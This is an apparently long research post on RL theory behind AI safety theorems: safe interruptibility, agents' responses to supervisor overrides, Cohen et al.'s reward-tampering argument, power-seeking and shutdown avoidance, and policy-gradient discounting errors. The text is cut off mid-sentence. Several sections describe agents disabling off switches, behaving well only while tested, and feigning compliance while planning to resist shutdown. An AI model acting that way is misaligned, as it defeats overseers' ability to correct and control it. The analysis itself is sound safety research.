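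Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that work. In one, after $n$ visits to a state, the agent explores with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and a button press fails with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. With two actions and both constants set to 1, the agent has a $1/(2n)$ chance of trying an action it would take only by exploring, at each visit where the operator presses the button. These chances add up to infinity, as the proof requires, but they amount to only about seven expected tries in the first million visits. The button reaches 99% reliability after 10,000 visits to the state. In the other schedule, the failure probability is proportional to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With the constant again set to 1, 99% reliability would take about $10^{43}$ steps.

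Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The agent, which no real computer could run, keeps a list of all such environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. If the button fails less and less often, the agent's average shortfall from uninterrupted optimal behaviour goes to zero. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. The result refutes the claim that every ideal learner would resist interruption, but the interruptions here are temporary and act directly on the agent's policy.

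They leave open whether methods that search over policies directly can have the same property. Policy gradients, and so PPO, belong to that group.

### How algorithms respond to overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the theory to overrides that depend on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the policy before letting it act. It proved that if the agent keeps visiting every state and action, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa still converge to the policy that would be optimal without overrides. The Bellman optimality equation has no term for the override, so its solution can't depend on it.

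They then compared four algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which costs it 3. One time in ten, the agent lands in the setting it didn't choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules:

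| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, forced to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | honest | exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. An honest agent that chose reality would have averaged 1.8. Ordinary Sarsa learned to stay away from the supervisor, but not to behave better under supervision. The evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that earn more, found the best policy, which was to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw afterwards, but it needed far more training data. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make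 the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Two grid worlds showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions replace most of its choices. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An engineer can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's interruptions as overrides, but must decide this in advance.

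An appendix tests REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. The agent chooses among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tends to carry out whichever options the policy makes least likely. REINFORCE eventually split its probability almost evenly between the two better options, for an expected reward of −0.54. Choosing at random would have earned 0, and the evolution strategy reached 0.55. The usual derivation of the policy gradient assumes that the policy itself generates the sampled actions, which is not true here. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work, so neither paper establishes how PPO would respond to overrides.

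### An agent that investigates its own reward

An agent that has to learn its environment also has to learn where its reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would therefore seize control of the reward signal.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers, starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the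 paper, so the agent will then try to control what the camera sees. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from damage or meddling, which puts the agent in competition with people for every resource.

Whether the test is worth making depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent loses 0.6 once by testing. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can then show the camera a 1 forever and gain 0.4 per step, or $0.4/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The test is worth making if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above $1.5(1-\gamma)$. This threshold is 1.5% at $\gamma = 0.99$ but 75% at $\gamma = 0.5$.

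The argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. The test is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
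6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents if winning is possible.

The first four lead to tampering, and the last two turn tampering into a catastrophe.

Turner challenges the start of the argument, holding that training need not produce agents that care about reward. An agent could understand the camera hypothesis and have no wish to act on it. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces reward and then do that, whatever its deeper motives. Cohen's reply is convincing for such games, but it doesn't show that the agent would use the same strategy on tasks it already understands.

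Cohen accepts that the other assumptions can also fail. An agent that has seen only chessboards might never consider that its reward comes from a computer's memory, though an agent with broad knowledge of the world would. Keeping an agent close to human behaviour, as the KL penalty in RLHF partly does, could make the second assumption false, but Cohen expects this constraint to become much less useful once agents surpass people. An agent with a short planning horizon would give up too much reward by running the test, and one that has stopped learning can't benefit from the result. Sealing the agent and its operator in a room, and ending the episode if anyone opens the door, might leave the agent with no way to gain power outside.

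*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that could tamper with its reward would also want to stop people from switching it off or undoing the tampering. Until it could do so safely, it might pursue its assigned reward only to avoid suspicion. This is a claim about the optimal policy and, as with the power-seeking theorem, training might not find that policy.

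### Which conclusions need unlimited exploration

The count in the power-seeking theorem still holds when the agent doesn't know the dynamics, because the agent's ignorance doesn't change which final states are best in the true environment. But whether a learning agent will reach those states depends on exploration, since a finite run can miss the better route, as in the earlier batches that contained no visit to HUB.

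A similar distinction applies to safe interruptibility. The solution to the Bellman optimality equation does not depend on interruptions, however little the agent explores, but Q-learning is guaranteed to reach that solution only if the agent never stops exploring. Until Q-learning reaches it, the agent can still learn to avoid places where it is often interrupted.

The same exploration can be dangerous. A tabular Q-learner that tries every action in every state will eventually try any reward tampering its environment allows, and will adopt it if it yields more reward. Cohen and colleagues' agent doesn't need to discover tampering by chance, because it can think of the experiment before trying it. Their argument therefore requires an agent that reasons about the source of its reward and acts on its conclusions, but it doesn't require known dynamics or unlimited exploration.

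## Whether missing theory is what stops engineers judging the theorems

Judging a safety theorem takes several abilities, and tabular theory supplies only some of them. Engineers may find the theorems hard to judge because they never learned this theory. If that is the whole problem, they can solve it by spending a few weeks learning the basics.

### What it takes to judge a theorem

The power-seeking theorem fixes an environment and makes a claim about most reward functions. An engineer usually has one reward function and many environments where the model will run. Suppose a designer gives the OFF state a reward of 2 and every other state a reward of at most 1. An agent that maximises average reward will then shut itself down in every environment where it can be sure of reaching OFF. The theorem can still be true in all those environments, because this reward function may be in the minority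 in each. To see this, an engineer has to read "every" and "most" carefully, a skill people learn from mathematics in general and not from reinforcement learning.

Theorems about limits in the discount factor need more specialised knowledge. In the shutdown example, let OFF pay 1 per step, A pay $x$, and the other states nothing. The agent prefers HUB when $\gamma x > 1$:

| Reward in A | The agent avoids OFF when $\gamma$ exceeds |
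|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.01 | 0.9901 |
| 1.001 | 0.9990 |

If A gives more reward than OFF, the agent avoids OFF once $\gamma$ is high enough, but no single $\gamma$ below 1 is high enough for all such rewards. An agent that maximises average reward avoids OFF in all three rows, while at $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the optimal agent still shuts itself down in the last two. Someone who reads "in the limit" as "at any realistic $\gamma$" would wrongly predict that it avoids OFF in those two cases.

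Engineers who train chatbots may rarely think about discounting. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning Motivation & Math*, gives 1 as the typical value of $\gamma$ for language models. That works because every answer ends, so the total reward is finite. The shutdown example never ends, and at $\gamma = 1$ both OFF and A would have infinite value.

The engineer also has to distinguish claims about optimal policies from claims about training runs. Tabular theory defines the optimum, but they need other knowledge to judge whether a particular piece of code moves a policy towards it.

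### What the courses teach

ARENA (2026), the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London that prepares people for technical work in AI safety. Its ninth round, in October and November 2026, included a week on reinforcement learning that covered the fundamentals, then policy gradients, PPO, RLHF and GRPO.

Slides from an earlier round, *Reinforcement Learning Basics Any% Speedrun* (Quarel, 2023), show how much theory the fundamentals can include. Before introducing neural networks, they list full observation among the core assumptions of an MDP, state that an optimal policy always exists, and explain how to compute one from known dynamics. They also contrast Q-learning with Sarsa, which is most of the background needed for the theorem on safe interruptibility.

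The slides are much briefer about when learning reaches the optimum. They state that Q-learning converges under "niceness" conditions but don't specify them. The slide that introduces policy gradients describes them as making good actions more likely until the policy converges to the optimal one, and lists no conditions. A student could easily conclude that a theorem about optimal policies also applies to PPO.

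For its eighth round, in mid-2026, ARENA (2026) asked 26 participants to rate themselves before and after the course. Their average rating for understanding concepts such as MDPs and Bellman equations rose from 4.0 to 8.1 out of 10, and their confidence in building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. They estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken 3.3 weeks. So people do enter the field feeling unsure of the theory, and they feel that a week largely fixes this. But these ratings measure confidence, so they don't show whether participants would interpret a theorem correctly.

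Stanford has two relevant courses, and neither requires the other. Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* (2026) lists tabular planning as the subject of the second lecture in CS234, two weeks before policy search. In that lecture, *Making Sequences of Good Decisions Given a Model of the World*, Brunskill (2026) assumes that the dynamics are known, as the power-seeking theorem does. Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more applied course, which reaches policy gradients in its second week and refers students who need the basics to two textbook chapters.

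Lambert's outline has even less tabular theory. It goes from a short review of MDPs, returns and value functions to deriving the policy gradient, and then to PPO and GRPO. In *Post-training course*, Lambert (2026) recommends only the basics of language modelling and machine learning as preparation.

At the other extreme, Harvard's *CS 2824* (2026) is a theory course with no programming. It spends two lectures on when policy gradient methods reach the global optimum.

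| Course | Tabular planning | When policy gradients reach the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | before PPO, in the 2023 slides | not listed |
| Stanford, CS234 | second lecture | not listed |
| Stanford, CS 224R | mostly assumed | not listed |
| Lambert | not listed | not listed |
| Harvard | first four lectures | two lectures |

None of the five published outlines lists average reward, partial observation, or results that hold for most reward functions, though lectures can cover more than their titles suggest. The closest match is a CS 224R lecture on training one agent for many goals. Some courses suggest further reading. For example, a 2025 University of Waterloo course lists convergence sections from Puterman's textbook on MDPs as optional reading.

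An engineer who has taken ARENA or CS234 has probably seen the Bellman optimality equation and calculations like the one in the shutdown example. The gaps in their knowledge are narrower than "tabular theory", and the most important is probably how an optimal policy relates to what the training code does.

### The discount factor that the code leaves out

That link can confuse experts too. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, a paper they revised in October 2026, examined a difference between the policy gradient in theory and in common code. The gradient of the expected discounted return is

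$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then following the current policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less inside $Q$, and the $\gamma^t$ in front also makes later *decisions* count less.

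Common code keeps the discounting inside $Q$ but drops the $\gamma^t$ in front. With that factor and $\gamma = 0.99$, a decision at step 500 would have less than 1% of the weight of the first decision, so the agent would learn very little from the later part of an episode. The gradient estimate near the start of the PPO paper also omits $\gamma^t$.

Dropping $\gamma^t$ makes little difference in the shutdown example. For the untrained policy, it raises the gradient for choosing A in HUB from 2.025 to 2.25. When every state and action has its own parameter, dropping $\gamma^t$ affects how fast the policy changes in each state but never reverses the direction of that change.

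Even so, the result may not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with an environment that has two decisions. In the first state, one button leads to the second state and the other ends the episode with no reward. In the second state, one button earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and both end the episode. Let $p$ be the probability of pressing the button that leads to the second state, and $q$ the probability of pressing the button that earns 1, each with its own parameter. The expected discounted return is $\gamma pq$.

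If an update is the gradient of some function, it gives the slope of a landscape, and anyone who walks around a closed loop must end at the height where they started. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and move $p$ and $q$ around a loop, adding up the slope along the way:

| Move | With $\gamma^t$ | Without $\gamma^t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, with $q = 0.1$ | +0.072 | +0.072 |
| Raise $q$ from 0.1 to 0.9, with $p = 0.9$ | +0.648 | +0.720 |
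| Lower $p$ back to 0.1, with $q = 0.9$ | −0.648 | −0.648 |
| Lower $q$ back to 0.1, with $p = 0.1$ | −0.072 | −0.080 |
| Total | 0 | +0.064 |

Without $\gamma^t$, the loop ends 0.064 higher than it began, so the update can't be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas compare second derivatives, which is an equivalent test. An update can still improve an objective without being its gradient, and training works well here, since both probabilities keep rising.

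### How training can approach the worst policy

Nota and Thomas's other main example is more worrying. The agent makes two decisions that matter, and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of pressing button 1 in every state:

| | Button 1 | Button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | +1 | −1 |
| Second decision | −2, then +100 | +2, then −100 |

Always pressing button 1 gives a total reward of 99, and always pressing button 2 gives −99. If $\gamma$ is 0, the discounted return is just the first reward, and button 1 is better by that measure too.

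When a policy chooses between two buttons, each decision contributes $p(1-p)$ times the difference between their $Q$ values. The first decision contributes $2p(1-p)$. The second contributes $-4p(1-p)$, because at $\gamma = 0$ the agent ignores the 100 that comes later. The correct gradient multiplies the second contribution by $\gamma^1 = 0$, so only the first remains and training raises $p$ towards 1. Common code counts both in full:

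$$2p(1-p) - 4p(1-p) = -2p(1-p)$$

This is negative for every $p$, so every update makes button 2 more likely. Training approaches the worst policy under both measures, even with exact averages and no noise.

A $\gamma$ of 0 is unrealistic, and in this environment any $\gamma$ above 0.01 solves the problem. But Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist at $\gamma = 0.99$ if episodes are long. For instance, there could be 500 steps before the second decision and another 500 before the reward of 100 or −100. At the second decision, the difference of 200 between those rewards is discounted to about 1.3, so button 2 looks better by 2.7. This is more than button 1's advantage of 2 at the first decision, so $p$ falls again. Both the discounted and the undiscounted return would still be higher with button 1.

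The failure depends on several states sharing a parameter, which is normal in neural networks and unavoidable when states look the same to the agent. Someone who knew only the tabular case, where dropping $\gamma^t$ never reverses the direction of a parameter's update, would have no reason to expect it.

The result doesn't show that PPO approaches the worst policy in practice. PPO takes several steps on a fixed batch, and other algorithms reuse old data or add terms to the objective, so their complete updates differ from the one in the proof. Code without $\gamma^t$ has worked well for years, and Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why. Dropping $\gamma^t$ changes nothing when $\gamma = 1$ or when an episode has only one action. Most chatbot training meets one of these conditions, so an engineer who works only on chatbots loses little by not knowing about the problem.

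Dropping $\gamma^t$ matters more to someone judging a safety theorem. The convergence proof for softmax policy gradients concerns the true gradient of the discounted return. When $\gamma$ is below 1, code that drops $\gamma^t$ follows a different update, so the proof would not cover it even without noise or neural networks.

### What the inventors of the algorithms wrote

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library. All eight algorithms leave out the explicit $\gamma^t$, but only one paper drew attention to this.

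Two papers made false claims about the gradient. One introduced the influential A3C algorithm and had about 2,900 citations by February 2020. Its background section describes the update without $\gamma^t$ as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return. The paper on ACKTR, a variant of A3C, makes essentially the same mistake. A third paper, on the SAC algorithm, overstated an earlier result when it explained that such methods optimise average reward instead. Nota and Thomas found three more papers misleading, though not strictly false. They did not include the PPO paper, because it describes its formula only as a commonly used estimate for a finite batch.

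These errors are the best evidence of a theoretical gap, because reviewers at leading conferences missed them and thousands of people read the papers. But they fit poorly with the claim that engineers need more tabular theory. The researchers who made them were inventing algorithms, and their papers define MDPs and value functions correctly. Their mistake was losing track of which objective their update corresponded to.

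Some teaching material makes the same mistake easy to make. Quarel derives the policy gradient with $\gamma = 1$, where the missing factor $\gamma^t$ equals 1. Lambert also derives it without discounting, then notes that one can discount the rewards in the resulting formula. Doing so with $\gamma$ below 1 gives the update without $\gamma^t$. Both derivations are correct for the undiscounted case, but a student who later sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 isn't warned that the factor is missing.

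### People who know the theory and still disagree

Turner knew the tabular theory and used it to prove the power-seeking theorem, but later rejected the theorem as a guide to trained models. Thorstad accepts the proof but rejects the conclusions people draw from it. Their objections are about what training produces and which rewards are likely, and a course on tabular planning would not settle either question.

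Turner's case even suggests that a lack of practical experience can make the theorems harder to judge. An engineer who has watched many training runs stall might have doubted sooner that convergence proofs describe real training.

This is one researcher's history, and it shows only that knowing the theory isn't enough. Some theory is still necessary to judge the theorems. Turner knew enough to say exactly which assumption failed. An engineer who dismisses every theorem about small environments will also dismiss the useful ones, such as the counterexamples in the off-switch game.

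### A test that would help settle it

ARENA's ratings measure confidence, and Nota and Thomas studied what researchers wrote about their own algorithms. A direct test would be to give engineers a theorem and check what they conclude from it.

The participants should be people who have trained models with PPO or RLHF but haven't worked on these theorems. The organisers would assign them at random to one of three one-day lessons: tabular theory, the behaviour of policy gradients in real training runs, or something unrelated. Everyone would then read the power-seeking theorem and the shutdown example and judge statements such as these:

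| Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| With five different rewards, an agent that maximises average reward avoids OFF in 80 of the 120 arrangements | True |
| If A pays twice as much as OFF and the other states pay nothing, the optimal agent avoids OFF at every $\gamma$ | False, because $\gamma$ must exceed 0.5 |
| Some $\gamma$ below 1 is high enough for every reward function under which A pays more than OFF | False |
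| An agent whose designer chose the rewards carefully will probably avoid OFF | Doesn't follow |
| A policy that PPO has trained for 100 updates will avoid OFF if the optimal policy does | Doesn't follow |

The second half would test whether participants can tell when a theorem is informative. They would see several small environments, each with a starting policy, a reward function and a training length, and predict how often the trained policy would shut itself down. The organisers would then run the training and score the predictions. Some runs should end near the optimal policy and others should not, so nobody can do well by always trusting the theorem or always ignoring it.

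If the lesson on tabular theory improved both the answers about the theorem and the predictions, missing theory would be a real obstacle. If it improved only the answers about the theorem, engineers would have learned to read the result without learning when to rely on it. If the lesson on policy gradients improved the predictions instead, knowledge of training would be the bigger gap. If the group with the unrelated lesson already did well on everything, the original explanation would be wrong.

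The test would need about 64 people in each group, or 192 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. That is more than seven ARENA cohorts of the size surveyed in 2026. It would also be worth asking theorists to make the same predictions. If they did no better than the engineers, more theory would be unlikely to help anyone judge what these theorems imply about training.

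## What the textbooks supply and what they leave out

An engineer who wants to check the power-seeking theorem needs only a few chapters from a large literature. The theorem relies on facts that many courses skip or state without proof: an agent that sees the state gains nothing from memory, an optimal policy exists, and one policy can stay optimal as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman, 2005), a standard reference of more than 600 pages, proves all of them. It covers policies with memory in chapter 5, discounted reward in chapter 6, average reward in chapters 8 and 9, and the limit in chapter 10.

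### Why memory doesn't help

Suppose START in the shutdown example also had an action for waiting. One policy waits once and then goes to HUB, so its choice at START depends on whether it has already waited. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted count at START is 1 for waiting and 0.9 for leaving.

A policy without memory produces the same counts if it waits with probability $1/1.9$, about 53%, whenever it is in START. Its expected discounted number of visits to START is then $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.526) = 1.9$, made up of 1 for waiting and 0.9 for leaving. The counts for all later states match too, so the two policies have the same expected return under every reward function.

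The trick works for any policy. If $\nu(s,a)$ is the discounted count of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the policy without memory is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_b \nu(s,b)}$$

The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* use this formula to show that ignoring policies with memory can't lower the best achievable return. This result doesn't give a single policy that is best from every starting state. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show in the draft monograph *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* that the best future return depends only on the agent's current state and not on how it got there, so picking the best action in each state is optimal from every starting state.

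Both arguments work only if the agent can see the state. In the two-button example, START and HUB look the same to the agent, but the formula can give a different button for each.

### One policy for every discount factor near 1

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor above some threshold below 1. David Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has such a policy.

In the shutdown example, let OFF pay 0.6 per step, A pay 0.7, and the other states nothing. Going to OFF returns $0.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and going through HUB to A returns $0.7\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. HUB is better when $0.7\gamma > 0.6$, which means that $\gamma$ must exceed $6/7$, or about 0.857:

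| $\gamma$ | Return from OFF | Return from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 2.24 |
| 6/7 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 0.9 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| 0.99 | 59.4 | 68.6 |

The Blackwell-optimal policy avoids shutdown, but the optimal policy at $\gamma = 0.8$ leads to it. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 0.6 and 0.7 to OFF, A and B. Under average reward, avoiding OFF is optimal in four of them. At $\gamma = 0.8$, shutdown is optimal in four, because OFF now wins with the middle reward as well as the highest. So a theorem's conclusion about what most reward functions favour in the limit can be false at the discount factor an engineer uses.

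*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls a threshold like $6/7$ the Blackwell discount factor. Many existing methods look for an average-optimal policy by solving the discounted problem at some $\gamma$ close to 1. The paper points out that this works only under assumptions that are strong or hard to verify.

Blackwell's theorem has a short proof. With a fixed policy, the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Two such ratios either agree everywhere or cross at finitely many points, and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. The ranking of these policies therefore stops changing after the last crossing, and a policy that is optimal beyond that point remains optimal as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

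With infinitely many states, there may be no last crossing. Suppose an agent in a corridor can stop after any number of steps $n$ and then collect $1 - 1/n$ per step forever. The best place to stop is after 4 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 32 steps at $\gamma = 0.999$, and it keeps moving farther along the corridor as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every $\gamma$ near 1. There is no average-optimal policy either, because stopping later always gives a higher average reward, but never stopping gives zero.

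Partial observation weakens the theorem too. In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille prove only that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

### What average reward ignores

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare split a policy's discounted value into its average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, a constant called the bias, and a remainder that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the rewards above, the two routes from START are worth

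$$\text{OFF:}\quad \frac{0.6}{1-\gamma} - 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{A:}\quad \frac{0.7}{1-\gamma} - 1.4 + 0.7(1-\gamma)$$

An agent that maximises average reward compares only 0.6 with 0.7. The constants $-0.6$ and $-1.4$ represent the reward lost by arriving late, and at $\gamma = 0.8$ they outweigh the gain from A.

If OFF and A both gave a reward of 0.7, the average rewards would tie. An average-optimal agent could then take either route, or wait in START for a thousand steps first. A Blackwell-optimal agent would go straight to OFF, because it is one step closer. *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, a 2026 paper, calls average reward "often too asymptotic" for this kind of reason. It also proves that a learner can confirm in finite time that it has found a Blackwell-optimal policy only in environments with a unique Bellman optimal policy, which roughly means no ties.

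Puterman covers average reward for multichain models, such as the shutdown example, in chapter 9. Readers can easily end up in chapter 8 instead, most of which is about unichain models. In a unichain model, any fixed policy eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. That isn't true of the shutdown example, where an agent can end up in OFF, A or B.

Such models can be very sensitive to small errors in the dynamics. If the rewards are again 0.6 and 0.7, but an agent in A or B has a one in a thousand chance per step of breaking down and landing in OFF, then every route eventually ends in OFF and has an average reward of 0.6. The average-optimal agent then has no reason to avoid shutdown. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same change lowers the value of A only from 7 to 6.99, and the agent still goes there. *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, edited by Feinberg and Shwartz,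 includes a survey by Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv of changes like this one, where a tiny probability alters where the agent can end up. An engineer should be suspicious of any safety theorem about average reward if such a rare breakdown could reverse its conclusion.

### Learning with unknown dynamics

*Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2020) mostly covers bandits, which are problems of repeated choice where actions don't affect later situations. Chapter 38 extends the theory to MDPs whose dynamics the agent doesn't know. It measures regret over one long run of $n$ steps by comparing the reward the agent collects with $n$ times the best average reward.

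The bound depends on the diameter $D$, the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. The shutdown example has an infinite diameter because the agent can never leave OFF. Suppose instead that someone returns the agent to START with probability $1/10$ at each step it spends in OFF, A or B. Getting from A to B then takes an average of 10 steps of waiting plus two moves, so $D = 12$.

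With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, an algorithm called UCRL2 has regret of at most

$$C\, D S \sqrt{A\, n \log(nSA/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter and proved the original version of this bound. They also showed that no algorithm can do better than about $\sqrt{DSAn}$ in every environment of a given size and diameter.

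UCRL2 records where each action has led and keeps a set of transition probabilities consistent with that record. It finds the most favourable environment in the set, computes the optimal policy for it, and follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Then it updates the set and repeats. Because the set includes environments where an untried button leads to an excellent state, UCRL2 presses that button, which avoids the earlier failure of the Q-learner that tried OFF first and never tried HUB.

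The proof has three steps:

1. The true environment is probably in the plausible set. The most favourable environment therefore promises at least as much average reward as the true optimum, and regret is at most the gap between what it promises and what the agent receives.
2. That gap comes from errors in the estimated transition probabilities. An error can cost at most about $D$ times its size, because an agent in the wrong state can reach any other state in $D$ steps on average. After $k$ tries of an action, the error is roughly $\sqrt{S/k}$.
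3. Adding up $1/\sqrt{k}$ over $k$ tries gives about $2\sqrt{k}$. Summed over all $SA$ pairs of states and actions, this is largest when the agent tries them equally often, which gives $\sqrt{SAn}$. Multiplying by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives the bound.

Regret can't exceed 1 per step, so the bound for the modified shutdown example, ignoring its constant and logarithm, is informative only after $D^2S^2A = 7{,}200$ steps. If the chance of a return to START were $1/1000$ instead of $1/10$, it would become informative only after about 50 million steps. If nobody ever returned the agent, the bound would never be informative.

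Lattimore and Szepesvári define a trap as a set of states that the agent can't leave, and they exclude traps for most of the chapter. A learner can find out that an action leads to a trap only by taking it, so they call it "hopeless" to compete with an agent that already knows. Permanent shutdown is a trap. One repair they mention is to restart the comparison when the agent gets trapped, so that its regret is measured only against what it could still achieve. But an agent that shut itself down on its first move would then have almost no regret, however much reward it had given up. An engineer can therefore learn very little from the standard learning guarantees about irreversible shutdown, which is the case that the power-seeking theorem is about.

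### Other books, and one researcher's selection

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* is the usual first textbook and the easiest one for an engineer, but it is less suited to checking a proof. *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (2024) points out that the textbook's chapters 3 and 4 omit some proofs and state some theorems imprecisely, and supplies what is missing.

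Agarwal and colleagues cover more of what an engineer does. Their chapters 11 to 13 are about policy gradients, including when these methods reach the optimum. The handbook by Feinberg and Shwartz is a collection of self-contained surveys. Its chapter by Lodewijk Kallenberg covers discounted reward, average reward and Blackwell optimality for finite MDPs, so it is a shorter alternative to much of Puterman. Feinberg and Shwartz also warn that terminology for policies isn't standard. Some authors use "stationary" only for policies that don't randomise, while others also use it for policies that do.

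Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical approach to AI alignment called the learning-theoretic agenda, keeps a self-study list for people interested in that research. Of the books above, it includes chapters 1 to 3 of the handbook, four of the eight parts of *Bandit Algorithms* (including the one with the MDP chapter), and Agarwal and colleagues' monograph. It also includes the paper by Jaksch and colleagues, several newer papers on regret, and books on computational complexity, game theory and category theory. It omits Puterman's book and Sutton and Barto's. Kosoy says she has not read every entry cover to cover. The list is for people who want to prove new theorems, and someone who only wants to judge existing ones needs to read much less.

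The most useful new textbook is probably *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (Puterman and Chan, 2026), the successor to Puterman's earlier book. Puterman and Chan wrote it for undergraduates and people studying alone, and have put near-final chapters online for free. Cambridge University Press announced the book for June 2026. It has separate chapters on average reward, partial observation and function approximation, but none on Blackwell optimality, so the older book is still the place to look for that. It concentrates on finite models and doesn't try to cover all the latest work in reinforcement learning.

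### A reading order for someone who knows PPO

| Reading | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, section 1.1 | Why can a theorem ignore policies with memory? |
| Agarwal and colleagues, chapters 11 to 13 | When does following the policy gradient lead to an optimal policy? |
| Puterman, sections 8.1, 8.2, 9.1 and 10.1 | Does a result about average reward, or about $\gamma$ near 1, hold at the $\gamma$ used in training? |
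| Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapter 38 | What does an agent lose by having to learn the dynamics, and what if it can't undo a mistake? |
| Puterman and Chan, chapter 8 | What changes when the agent can't see the state? |

Policy gradients come second because the engineer already knows the algorithm and those chapters fill the main gap left by the courses. Someone who trains only single-turn chatbots could stop after those chapters, but someone who trains agents for long tasks should read the rest. A chatbot's answer always ends, and Lattimore and Szepesvári note that average reward is meaningless when every policy reaches a final state, because all policies are then equally good.

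Lattimore and Szepesvári expect readers to know only basic calculus and some linear algebra, and say that most of their chapters take an afternoon. They wrote the book partly for practitioners, who need to know which assumptions matter and how to change an algorithm when an assumption fails.

### What the books leave out

None of these books has a chapter on results that hold for most reward functions, but Turner and colleagues' proof requires only the idea of swapping two entries in a list. Other gaps are harder to fill. Agarwal and colleagues give PPO about a page, neural network policies less than a page, and partial observability two pages. Feinberg and Shwartz leave incomplete information out of the handbook's main scope.

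The most serious gap is how neural networks generalise. Theorists usually handle function approximation by assuming that the network's average error over the training states is small. This limits the error in a particular state only if that state came up often enough. If the average error is 0.01 and a state made up one in 10,000 of the training samples, the error there could be as large as 100, and if the state never came up, the assumption places no limit on the error there.

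Classical learning theory, which is also on Kosoy's list, doesn't fill the gap. Its simplest bound concerns a learner that picks one of $N$ possible functions and fits $m$ random examples perfectly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new examples it gets wrong is at most

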